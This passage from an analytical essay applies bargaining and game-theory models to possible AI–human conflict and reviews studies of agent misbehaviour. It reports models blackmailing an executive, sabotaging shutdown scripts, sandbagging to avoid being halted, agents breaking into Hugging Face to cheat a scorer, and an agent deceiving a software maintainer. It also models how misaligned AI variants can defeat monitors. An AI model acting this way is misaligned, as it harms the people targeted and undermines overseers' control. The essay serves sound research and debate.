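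Researchers would also have to check how the company trained the agent. If the company had built in some self-preservation, as Hinton says the industry already does, an agent that copied itself to survive would be following its design. Two comments under Boudry's essay cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. That incident would count against Boudry's view only if the agents had an aim beyond the task OpenAI had set them.

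## The view that the situation would cause the conflict

Even if a capable machine wanted things that people also want, it is not obvious why the two would fight instead of making a deal. Governments often quarrel over borders and money, and they usually settle because a war would leave both sides worse off than a compromise would.

Some writers think the situation itself would cause the conflict. Two sides that would both prefer a deal may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if they can't trust each other to keep the deal. This can happen even if neither side hates the other and the machine has not taken up any human group's quarrel.

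### Why a deal usually beats a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) started from the fact that war harms both sides, so both would have been better off reaching the same result without fighting. Leaders know this in advance, so showing that each side had something to gain doesn't fully explain a war. An explanation also has to show what kept the leaders from reaching a settlement that both preferred.

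In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human labour across much of the economy. He assumes these systems have goals that conflict with humanity's, anticipate what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. He doesn't think they would need a government of their own, because loosely organised systems could still fight something like a civil war.

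Suppose the AI and humanity are dividing resources worth 100 points. If they fight, the winner takes everything. The AI has a 60% chance of winning, and the war costs each side 10 points. On average the AI gets 60 − 10 = 50 points from fighting and humans get 40 − 10 = 30. The AI therefore prefers any share above 50 to a war, and humans prefer any deal that leaves them more than 30. Any AI share between 50 and 70 beats war for both. In general:

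*p* − *AI's cost* < *AI's share* < *p* + *humans' cost*

Here *p* is the AI's chance of winning, and the other quantities are fractions of the total. The range is 20 points wide because a war would destroy 20 points, which the two sides can share if they keep the peace. A stronger AI moves the range without narrowing it. If its chance of winning were 90%, both sides would prefer any AI share between 80 and 100 points to war. In this model, greater strength gets the AI better terms but doesn't give it a reason to fight.

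Fearon assumes that neither side likes to gamble, so each would take a certain 50 points at least as gladly as an even chance of 100 or nothing. Some machines might not fit this assumption. If a machine's goal required 80 points and any smaller share was useless to it, it would prefer a war with a 60% chance of success to any deal humans would accept, since they would offer at most 70. The machine's goal would then cause the conflict, rather than the situation.

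### Disagreeing about who would win

Now suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 80%, while humans put it at 40%. The AI expects 80 − 10 = 70 points from a war, so it demands at least 70. Humans expect 60 − 10 = 50 points for themselves, so they offer the AI at most 50, and no split satisfies both. If a war takes 10 points from each side, no deal is possible when the AI's estimate of its chances is more than 20 percentage points above the humans' estimate.

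According to Fearon, the two sides can't simply trust each other's evidence, because each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't and has a reason to exaggerate to get a better deal.

Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually bad between AI and humanity. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. There would be no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and weapons that kill people, such as germs, might not harm a machine. People may also be overconfident. Someone who thinks an AI could never be more than a docile tool will put its chance of winning at zero, and in the example would offer it no more than 10 points.

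Goldstein adds that AIs and humans may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Fearon wouldn't count this as a disagreement between fully rational parties, who should reach the same estimate from the same information. Sharing test results can't prevent conflict caused by a difference in reasoning. Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, but also designing AI systems to analyse information more as people do.

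A machine might also hide its strength. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models an AI that people would halt if they knew how capable it was. If staying in operation is worth 10 points to the AI and testers have a 30% chance of detecting that it is underperforming on purpose, the AI benefits from hiding its ability as long as doing so sacrifices fewer than 7 points. If highly capable AIs aren't too common, all of them hide, and testers can no longer tell which AIs are capable. A well-meaning AI has the same reason to hide if it values staying in operation, so in this model hiding isn't evidence of hostility. But hiding could still lead people to offer the AI too little.

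### When one side is getting stronger

Two sides can agree about the odds and still fight if the odds are changing. Suppose humans and an AI are dividing 100 points, and a war would take 10 from each side. The AI has a 30% chance of winning now and will have an 80% chance later. Humans can expect 60 points (70 − 10) if they fight now. If they wait, the AI will expect 70 points (80 − 10) from a war and won't accept less, so humans will get at most 30. Humans may therefore strike first. The AI can predict this, and it may attack before they do if surprise would improve its odds.

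The AI can expect only 20 points from fighting now, so both sides would prefer a deal that permanently gave it a share between 20 and 40. But the AI would have to keep its promise after its chance of winning had risen to 80%, when it could get at least 70 by breaking the promise. This is a commitment problem. Fearon stresses that a shift in power causes war between rational parties only if they are also unable to make a binding promise about what happens afterwards.

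The AI could try to prevent a war by giving up more now, but it can only give so much. Suppose the resources yield 100 points a year for ten years, the AI's chance of winning a war rises from 30% to 80% after the first year, and each side loses 10 points in total if they fight. If humans fight at once, they can expect 0.7 × 1,000 − 10 = 690 points. If they wait, the AI can let them have all 100 points in the first year. After that, it can expect 0.8 × 900 − 10 = 710 of the remaining 900 points from a war, which leaves at most 190 for humans. Waiting is therefore worth at most 290 points to them, far less than fighting.

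Goldstein's historical examples include Sparta's fear of a growing Athens and Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. He expects AI to gain power faster than any rising country. More data and computing power keep making AI systems more capable, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may learn to improve themselves. Sudden jumps worry him most because later work by Fearon suggests that rational parties may be able to keep reaching bargains while power shifts gradually. He proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting how far AI systems can improve other AI systems.

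Some deals would also shift power themselves. Suppose letting people keep a working off switch reduces the AI's chance of winning from 60% to 10%. People could then renegotiate and offer it no more than 20 points. The AI would therefore have reason to refuse the switch even if people promised it 60 points in return.

An off switch also looks impossible to divide. Fearon notes that people have ways around this, such as the lotteries Mafia dons seem to have used to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. Both sides might prefer tossing a coin for the switch to fighting a war over it, but the coin toss avoids war only if the loser accepts the result.

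In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni suggests that advanced AIs could make binding promises in ways humans can't, perhaps by using tools that let others inspect their workings. His model covers bargaining between AIs, so people would need tools they trusted before they could benefit. Binding promises can also lead to conflict. If one AI has committed to demanding 50% of a resource and another to demanding 70%, neither can back down, and they may end up fighting.

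*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions, failures of information or commitment, are necessary for war but not sufficient. It compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### Keeping a war limited

Human armies sometimes hold back during war, for instance by sparing civilians or not using nuclear weapons. Goldstein treats this as a coordination problem and illustrates it with the following payoffs.

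| | Humans fight a total war | Humans fight a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| AI fights a total war | Each gets 0.1 | AI gets 0.3, humans get 0 |
| AI fights a limited war | AI gets 0, humans get 0.3 | Each gets 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

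People often solve such problems with focal points, which are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise. Goldstein takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose examples include rivers, coastlines and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Many focal points depend on the two sides being alike. An army may spare the enemy's cities hoping that the enemy will spare its own, but an AI may have no cities or civilians. Its data centres may even be in human cities, so people couldn't attack them without killing other people.

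Goldstein suggests deliberately creating similarities. People could give AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, or publish a list that matches each human city with a group of computers that people would destroy in retaliation.

The lack of focal points better explains why a war might become terrible than why it would start. In Fearon's model, more destructive wars make deals easier to find. If each side expected to lose 40 points in a war instead of 10, both would prefer any deal that gave the AI a share between 20 and 100 to fighting.

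### What hatred would change

Fearon's argument has an exception for states that enjoy fighting "for its own sake". A spiteful machine is similar, because it subtracts *s* times the other side's payoff from its own.

In the first example, the AI has a 60% chance of winning and both sides know it. If both sides have *s* = 1, each cares only about the gap between its own share and the other's. A war takes 10 points from each side, which leaves the expected gap unchanged, so avoiding the war is worth nothing to either. The range of deals from 50 to 70 shrinks to a single deal, an AI share of 60, at which both sides are indifferent between peace and war.

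If only the AI is spiteful, some deal always survives. The smallest share it will accept is:

*minimum AI share* = (50 + 70*s*) / (1 + *s*)

This equals 50 when *s* = 0, 60 when *s* = 1 and 68 when *s* = 9. It approaches 70 as *s* grows but never reaches it. Humans without spite prefer any AI share below 70 to a war, so in this model one-sided spite leaves humans with worse terms but doesn't cause a war by itself.

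Hatred on both sides is more dangerous. If both sides have *s* = 2, the AI demands at least 63 points and humans offer at most 57, so they fight even though they agree about the odds and can trust each other's promises. More generally, a deal is possible only if the two values of *s* multiply to 1 or less, so people's hatred of machines matters as much as machines' hatred of people. Goldstein worries that leaders could make AI a scapegoat for lost jobs, and that people might enjoy making machines suffer because they see them as outsiders.

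One-sided hatred can also contribute to a war that has another cause. When neither side is spiteful, a deal is possible even if the two sides disagree by up to 20 percentage points about the AI's chance of winning. If the AI has *s* = 1, the limit falls to 10 points. If people built a machine to hate, a smaller error about its chance of winning could therefore lead to war, even if the hatred alone wasn't enough to start one.

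### Trade and legal rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein (2026) think that present law pushes people and AI towards conflict. Under that law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If, for example, an AI's goals overlap 40% with the company's, and the company can replace it with one whose goals overlap 80%, the company will want to switch off or retrain the first AI. Like Russell's coffee robot, that AI has a reason to resist. Its resistance then gives the company, and perhaps the government, a stronger reason to shut it down.

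Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 40 points if both hold back and 10 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 60 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 10 points instead of 40.

Salib and Goldstein reject two legal remedies. Punishing AIs that misbehave would add little deterrence, because a misaligned AI already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be shut down arbitrarily would also be unreliable, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable. Such a right is also roughly zero-sum, since humans lose about as much as the AI gains.

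They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Corporations already have these rights, although they aren't human and often have goals that other people don't share. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't work between an AI and humanity, because nobody would be left to sue if either side broke it. But they could make many small bargains that courts could enforce. For example, an AI might provide a cancer cure in exchange for computing power to use for its own goals.

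If each side earned another 5 points a year from trade for ten years, peace would be worth 40 + 50 = 90 points. A side that expected the other to hold back would then do better by holding back too, since attacking would bring it only 60. Trade in this example makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein say that these rights are not a complete solution. An AI that can own property can also accumulate it, so trade could cause the kind of power shift that makes promises hard to trust. Their remedy also requires people to have something worth buying. They argue that people could have something to sell for longer than many expect, because they might keep a comparative advantage at some tasks even if AI became better at all of them. An AI might still pay a person to do its filing if its own time were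 worth more on other tasks.

### A machine that people might switch off

Denis Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when a machine would do better by attacking than by accepting the risk of a shutdown. The machine earns 1 point in each step of time. If it cooperates, people have a chance *q* of switching it off for good in each step. If it attacks, it pays a one-off cost and is then safe forever. It will attack only if the cost is below this threshold:

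*highest cost worth paying* = γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *q*))

Again, γ sets how much later rewards count. The first fraction is the total reward from attacking, before subtracting any losses from the attack itself, and the second is the expected reward from cooperating. If γ = 0.99 and *q* is 1%, the threshold is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the machine would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to be safe. A machine with γ = 0.9 gives later rewards less weight and would give up fewer than 4 steps' worth, even if *q* were 10%. One with γ = 0.5 and *q* = 50% wouldn't attack even if the attack itself caused it no losses.

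Saklakov then considers people who know the machine's incentives. If the machine would lose nothing by attacking, people have a reason to shut it down first, and there is no stable peace. If it would lose by attacking, both sides can leave each other alone. So Saklakov wants developers to give machines goals that would make them lose a great deal by attacking people, though he warns that checking whether developers have succeeded may be too complex in practice.

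This conclusion depends on a fixed chance of shutdown. If *q* is zero, the threshold is −1 however patient the machine is, so it would gain nothing by attacking and would lose one step's reward. In this model, the machine would therefore have no reason to attack if people could credibly promise never to switch it off. Saklakov's conflict is thus partly another commitment problem, and it is hard to solve because giving up the off switch would also weaken people.

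Saklakov also assumes that an attack always succeeds. If a failed attack led to an immediate shutdown, the patient machine in the first example would need about a 51% chance of success before attacking was worthwhile, even if attacking had no other downside. Uncertainty about success could therefore deter a machine that the original model predicts would attack.

### When people have less to offer

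These models assume an AI whose goals conflict with people's, so they don't explain why the goals conflict. Goldstein gives familiar reasons to expect a conflict, including instrumental convergence and the difficulty of training AI to want what people want. If the sceptics are right that machines won't have such goals unless people supply them, people and machines will have nothing to bargain over. The situation alone is therefore not enough to cause a war.

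The bargaining model also stops being useful when one side is much stronger than the other. Goldstein compares such a case to people stepping on anthills. If the AI were certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, it would have no reason to accept less than all 100 points. He thinks the model applies across a wide middle range of AI capabilities. But he also argues, in discussing power shifts, that AI may improve very quickly. If it does, it might not stay in that range for long.

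Mohseni uses a model with six main variables to study what happens as AI leaves that range, and he compares a peaceful deal with life before AI rather than with war. In the first example, peace leaves humans with 30 to 50 points. If they had all 100 before the AI arrived, they might be worse off even without a war, unless the AI made the remaining resources much more productive.

| Variable | Meaning |
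|---|---|
| Capability | How much the AI achieves with each unit of resources |
| Independence | The fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without human help |
| Alignment | How much weight the AI puts on human welfare compared with its own goal |
| Humans' cost of conflict | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| AI's cost of conflict | The output the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its maximum |
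| Bargaining power | The AI's other advantages, such as patience and speed |

If the AI doesn't care about people at all, they can stay as well off as before only while they have enough leverage:

*share humans need* < *AI's dependence on humans* + *AI's cost of conflict*

Suppose people need 20% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI would lose half its productivity without them, they have enough leverage. If it would lose only 10%, they don't, unless they can also threaten to destroy, say, 15% of its output. If the AI then becomes ten times as productive and people can still do only the same amount of damage, they can threaten only 1.5% of its output, and their total leverage falls to 11.5%. Enough leverage makes a good deal possible, but an AI with strong bargaining power might still push people below their old standard of living.

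Capability affects this result only indirectly. Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that more capable AI will depend less on people and be harder for them to hurt. People could keep their leverage if new kinds of work kept making them useful. His result challenges Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because an AI that gains nothing from trading with people has no reason to keep the peace for the sake of trade. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable AIs from their proposal for this reason.

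Once people lose their leverage, they depend on the AI caring about them. If the AI's goals are insatiable, Mohseni finds that the alignment required gets ever closer to perfect as capability grows. An AI that doesn't need people might leave them alone, and he accepts that they would then lose nothing. But an AI could also make people worse off without a war, as a side effect of outbidding them for land and energy.

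Keeping AI aligned may also require constant enforcement. Mohseni considers a population in which AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share for humans, and misaligned ones leave nothing. The misaligned variants spread if the average penalty for misalignment is smaller than the share that aligned variants give up:

*chance of detection* × *fraction of resources removed* < *share left to humans*

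If aligned variants leave 20% of their resources to humans, and monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 30% of their resources, the misaligned variants lose only 15% on average, so they spread. If the monitors take 60%, the average loss is 30%, and the misaligned variants die out.

That protection can fail if the monitors are AIs from the same population. As misaligned variants become more common, fewer monitors do their job. In the second case, the average penalty falls below 20% once misaligned variants make up more than a third of the population, and the variants then take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

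He also finds a commitment problem that could stop AI development without a war. People who expect worse terms from a more capable AI may halt its development while they still can, even if both sides would gain from continuing under a binding promise. He recommends building ways to enforce such promises before people lose their bargaining power, because later the AI could dictate the terms.

Humans may also be unable to bargain as a single party. If several groups can each supply the chips or labour that an AI needs, then in Mohseni's model they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Humans could therefore lose most of their leverage by competing with one another, even if none of them gave a machine a hostile goal.

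## Evidence on whether machines act against people without a designed motive

Bargaining models can predict what a machine would do if its goals conflicted with people's, but not whether real machines have such goals. Since 2025, researchers have looked for evidence by giving AI agents ordinary jobs and then making people an obstacle to finishing them. In July 2026, agents attacked real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests, although nobody had told them to.

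Four explanations of this behaviour compete, and each makes a different prediction about what would stop it.

| Explanation | Why the machine acts against people | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of a task | People stand between it and the end of its job | Removing the clash between the job and the people |
| Role-play | The prompt reads like a story about a rogue AI | Taking the drama out of the prompt |
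| Imitation | It picked up the habit from text by or about people and AIs | Training it on text that shows better habits |
| A lasting aim | It wants something, such as staying in operation, whatever its job is | Only a change to the aim itself |

A model is role-playing only if it treats its situation as fiction, but it could show an imitated habit even when it treats the situation as real. More than one explanation can apply at once, since a model might pursue an ordinary task the way a film villain would.

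### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a study in which language models worked as agents at a fictional company. A model learned from the company's emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 79% of the time. In a deliberately extreme version, a model could leave the executive to die by cancelling an emergency alert.

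Anthropic separately varied whether the model's assigned goal conflicted with what the company now wanted and whether the company was about to replace the model. Like the invoice-sorting agent described earlier, a model whose only goal is its task should accept a replacement that would do the same work.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that models produced blackmail even when their replacement had identical goals. Pursuing the task doesn't explain this well, but an aim to stay in operation would, provided the models believed the emails about the replacement.

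Role-play would also explain the blackmail. When a story gives an AI a deadline and someone's guilty secret, blackmail is the obvious next scene, no matter who takes over the AI's job afterwards. The same paper cites work by Gomez (2025) in which two models produced coercive messages without a goal conflict or an imminent threat to their autonomy. The models would have had little reason to write such messages in self-defense, but they might have written them to continue a thriller.

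Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive significantly more often when its written reasoning treated the scenario as real, which seems to count against role-play as the explanation. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* suggests that such models have learned to comply as a form of appeasement, and that a threat they take to be real leads them to coerce people. However, a model that suspects a test may behave well because it expects someone to be watching. A character in a thriller also believes the danger is real, so a model playing that character would write as if it were.

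Unclear instructions might be part of the explanation. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for this, noting that models comply with shutdown in simple scenarios without a goal conflict. But it acknowledges that when Anthropic put explicit safety warnings in some prompts, models still resorted to blackmail and still made choices that let the executive die.

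In terms of the grid example, the blackmail fits self-defence. The model threatened to reveal the executive's affair unless he dropped his plan, and dropping it would have kept the model in operation. A spiteful model might have exposed him whether or not he gave in.

### What retraining changed

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's own models resorted to blackmail. They considered whether training in good behaviour had accidentally encouraged it, whether the models had drawn a bad lesson from training in other skills, and whether the safety training had left gaps. They concluded that the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations, so the models had learned little about how to behave when they could take actions. They fell back on what they had learned from ordinary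 text, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and did what they expected an AI in that story to do. Kutasov and colleagues think these expectations probably came from science fiction.

This account combines role-play with imitation, and two experiments support it. In one, a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. A lasting aim of staying in operation shouldn't depend on the machine's name, so this result is evidence against such an aim. It doesn't rule one out, because the model still misbehaved fairly often when it was called Claude.

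In the other experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories in which fictional AIs behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The imitation explanation predicts this drop, but the drop does not prove it, because any lasting aim a model has must also come from its training, and different training might weaken that aim too.

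Kutasov and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also gave good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma rather than facing one itself.

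The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's blackmail evaluation, compared with an earlier rate of 96%. The zeros are weaker evidence of a real improvement for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic trained both on scenarios much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which had no such training. The later models' zeros are better evidence, but Anthropic had published the scenario by then, and models that learned about it from the internet might recognise it. The scores also come from the company that makes the models.

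### Maths problems and an off switch

Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, tested resistance to shutdown more directly in 2025. It gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the script, sometimes even after Palisade told it to allow the shutdown.

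Unlike the emails in the blackmail scenario, this test supplied no villain or secret. But two of its instructions conflicted, because a model that accepted the shutdown could not finish its maths. Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that this conflict explained the results, so they built a similar test to find out. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour changed with the wording. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs.

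| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Complying took priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

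Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to save work or hand in the answers early, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. In the runs that failed after the advance warning, the model's written reasoning always mentioned finishing its main task or keeping its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also mentioned the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

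The fourth row is the strongest evidence against a survival drive. A model driven to keep running for its own sake should have resisted most when it faced being wiped, but Gemini never resisted in that case. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in 500 runs with the clarified instructions.

Palisade had less success when it clarified its own instructions. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording mostly reduced resistance, but Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%. The researchers concluded that neither ambiguity nor survival behaviour could fully explain the results. Google DeepMind's own test also produced less compliance with Palisade's wording than with DeepMind's, which suggests that small differences in phrasing matter a great deal. Grok 4's rise may be too small to mean much, but if ambiguity alone had caused its resistance,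 clearer instructions should have reduced it sharply.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* goes further, arguing that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is a fair point about how common the behaviour is, but the results for o3 and Grok 4 show that a model can sabotage an off switch without being designed to.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that the researchers' explanation of the behaviour did not make it less worrying, because instrumental convergence never required a survival instinct. The commenter argued that the clarified instructions worked because current models prioritize following instructions over finishing the task. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a narrow version of instrumental convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because it would prevent the model from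 completing its current task, and that they showed no sign of a general tendency, learned in training, to stay in operation.

Both positions treat the maths problems as the source of the motive. They disagree mainly about what will happen as models get better at long tasks. The commenter expects developers to run out of instructions to add, because they cannot list every harmful shortcut in advance.

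### Agents that keep working

In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues tested newer models in more ordinary conditions. They inserted a request to stop into records of agents fixing software, using a computer terminal or helping real developers, and observed how a model responded. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its real operator. The 63,000 tests covered every combination of seven models, 150 tasks, six kinds of request and ten points of interruption.

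The models failed to comply in 0.8% of the software tests, 3.6% of the terminal tests and 1.4% of the tests based on developers' conversations. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model that anyone can download, had the highest rate in any setting, at 11.7% in the terminal tests. These rates are far below the rate Palisade found for Grok 4, but the tests differ too much to show that models have improved. Most failures in the software and terminal tests were also much milder than sabotaging a switch, as the model issued another work command.

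The models' stated reasons included putting the task first, being nearly finished and doubting that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was real but still asked for a delay because it had not submitted its finished repair. Biyani and colleagues warn that stated reasons do not establish a model's underlying motivation.

The differences between requests are more informative because they don't rely on what a model wrote about itself. Requests that said the task had been cancelled and the work would not be used produced the fewest failures in all three settings. This fits an agent that keeps working because it thinks the work is wanted. An agent with a lasting aim of staying in operation, or one that cared about finishing the job even if nobody wanted it, should have resisted cancellation at least as much as any other request.

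Some apparent resistance may serve the operator. Claude Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of the terminal tests in a version without signatures, compared with none when it could check the request. When the researchers hid a false order to stop inside a file, Fable 5 obeyed it once in 32 attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 times. An agent that stops for anybody would be easy to sabotage, so an operator might prefer one that ignores orders it can't verify.

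### Hostility learned from bad code

Models can also become hostile in conversation after training on seemingly unrelated material. In a study later published in Nature, Betley and colleagues further trained well-behaved language models on answers containing insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and troubling answers to general questions, some of them hostile to humans. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

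Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the examples presented as educational, so security holes alone weren't enough to cause the change. A programmer who plants a hole in a customer's software without mentioning it seems to mean harm, unlike a teacher who shows the same hole to a class. The models that did change may have learned to write like that programmer and then done the same on other subjects.

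The models would then be imitating a character that nobody asked them to play. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as an erosion of earlier safety training, which is compatible with that reading because a model that loses some of its safety training would fall back on the habits it absorbed from ordinary text, much as Kutasov and colleagues think Claude did.

These answers come closer to spite than any of the other evidence, since the models expressed ill will that didn't help them with any task. But words alone don't show that the models would give anything up to harm people. The experiment is better evidence that hostility can spread from one kind of training to another, as it might in a weapon trained to treat everyone who interferes as an enemy.

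### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face's real systems. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and files, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They accessed private repositories and several private database records before Hugging Face shut them out.

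OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), traces the attack to an attempt to cheat on the test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had already worked out the passing answers, but believed a scoring program would read their records and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. They hoped data held by Hugging Face would help them fool the program. OpenAI had not turned on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

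METR used an AI model to label the reasons that 100 agents gave around the time they joined. One agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login details in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
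| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were meant to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

None of these reasons is a wish to hurt Hugging Face or its users. In terms of the grid example, the agents broke in as a means to something else. METR had no time to check the labels in detail, so they may contain errors, but the agents' messages also show that the agents worked mainly on ways to trick the scorer.

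An impossible task gives even a fairly cautious agent a reason to cheat. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for passing and nothing for failing, and cheating has a 5% chance of success. An honest attempt is the better choice if it has a 60% chance, but if the task is impossible, an honest attempt earns no points and cheating becomes the better choice, unless the agent gives some weight to honesty or to the people it would harm.

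Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and some wondered whether the attack was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But another agent refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it considered the email manipulative. METR found only a handful of cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents tried to do so.

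Two-thirds of the sample also sought infrastructure or login details that might be useful later, which resembles the general resource-seeking that instrumental convergence predicts. Pursuing a task can therefore lead to aims well beyond it, at least while the task lasts.

Role-play explains less here than in the blackmail study, because OpenAI had not written a story about a rogue AI, and hundreds of agents spent days on dull technical problems that did not resemble one. Imitation of humans may still have played a part, since people commonly excuse their behaviour by saying that their peers do the same. But an agent could also treat its peers' behaviour as evidence about what works.

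### A volunteer in the way

Two weeks later, agents in a British government test targeted individual people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had set seven models a cybersecurity challenge. The models had internet access, and their developers' misuse filters were switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

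In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. He refused, and AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed. According to Scientific American, AISI called it the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

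AISI concludes that the agent did all this to complete its task. Deceiving the maintainer was a means of getting his approval, and approval from a less careful person would have served just as well. The lack of ill will would have mattered little to him, since the agent still researched him and tried to manipulate him.

Errors in their instructions led some of the agents to believe wrongly that they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. This resembles the OpenAI case. However, AISI found the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended, so the behaviour does not require an impossible task.

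The choice of model may also matter. Agents acted outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%), compared with 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%). If the task alone produced the behaviour, the rates should have been more similar. The comparison is rough because one agent's sustained effort produced most of the actions, and later agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind.

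AISI says its evidence is mixed on whether the agent thought it was acting in a fictional setting. If it did, role-play would partly explain its behavior, but the maintainer received the same messages either way. An agent that can't tell a test from the real world is dangerous even if it would never knowingly deceive a real person.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Nobody knows how many runs passed without such an incident, so the number can't show how often agents behave this way.

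### Loyalty to other machines

Pursuing a task explains most of what the agents did in July, but not how they treated one another. At OpenAI, agents shared discoveries that did not raise their own scores. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help others. In one exchange, an agent got permission to run such an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", and it decided to run it.

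The volunteering is some evidence against the view that the agents had a lasting goal of surviving. Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they were near the end of their runs or believed the scorer would fail them anyway. But one agent still had a very large budget left and worried about giving it up, and it agreed after others pressed it.

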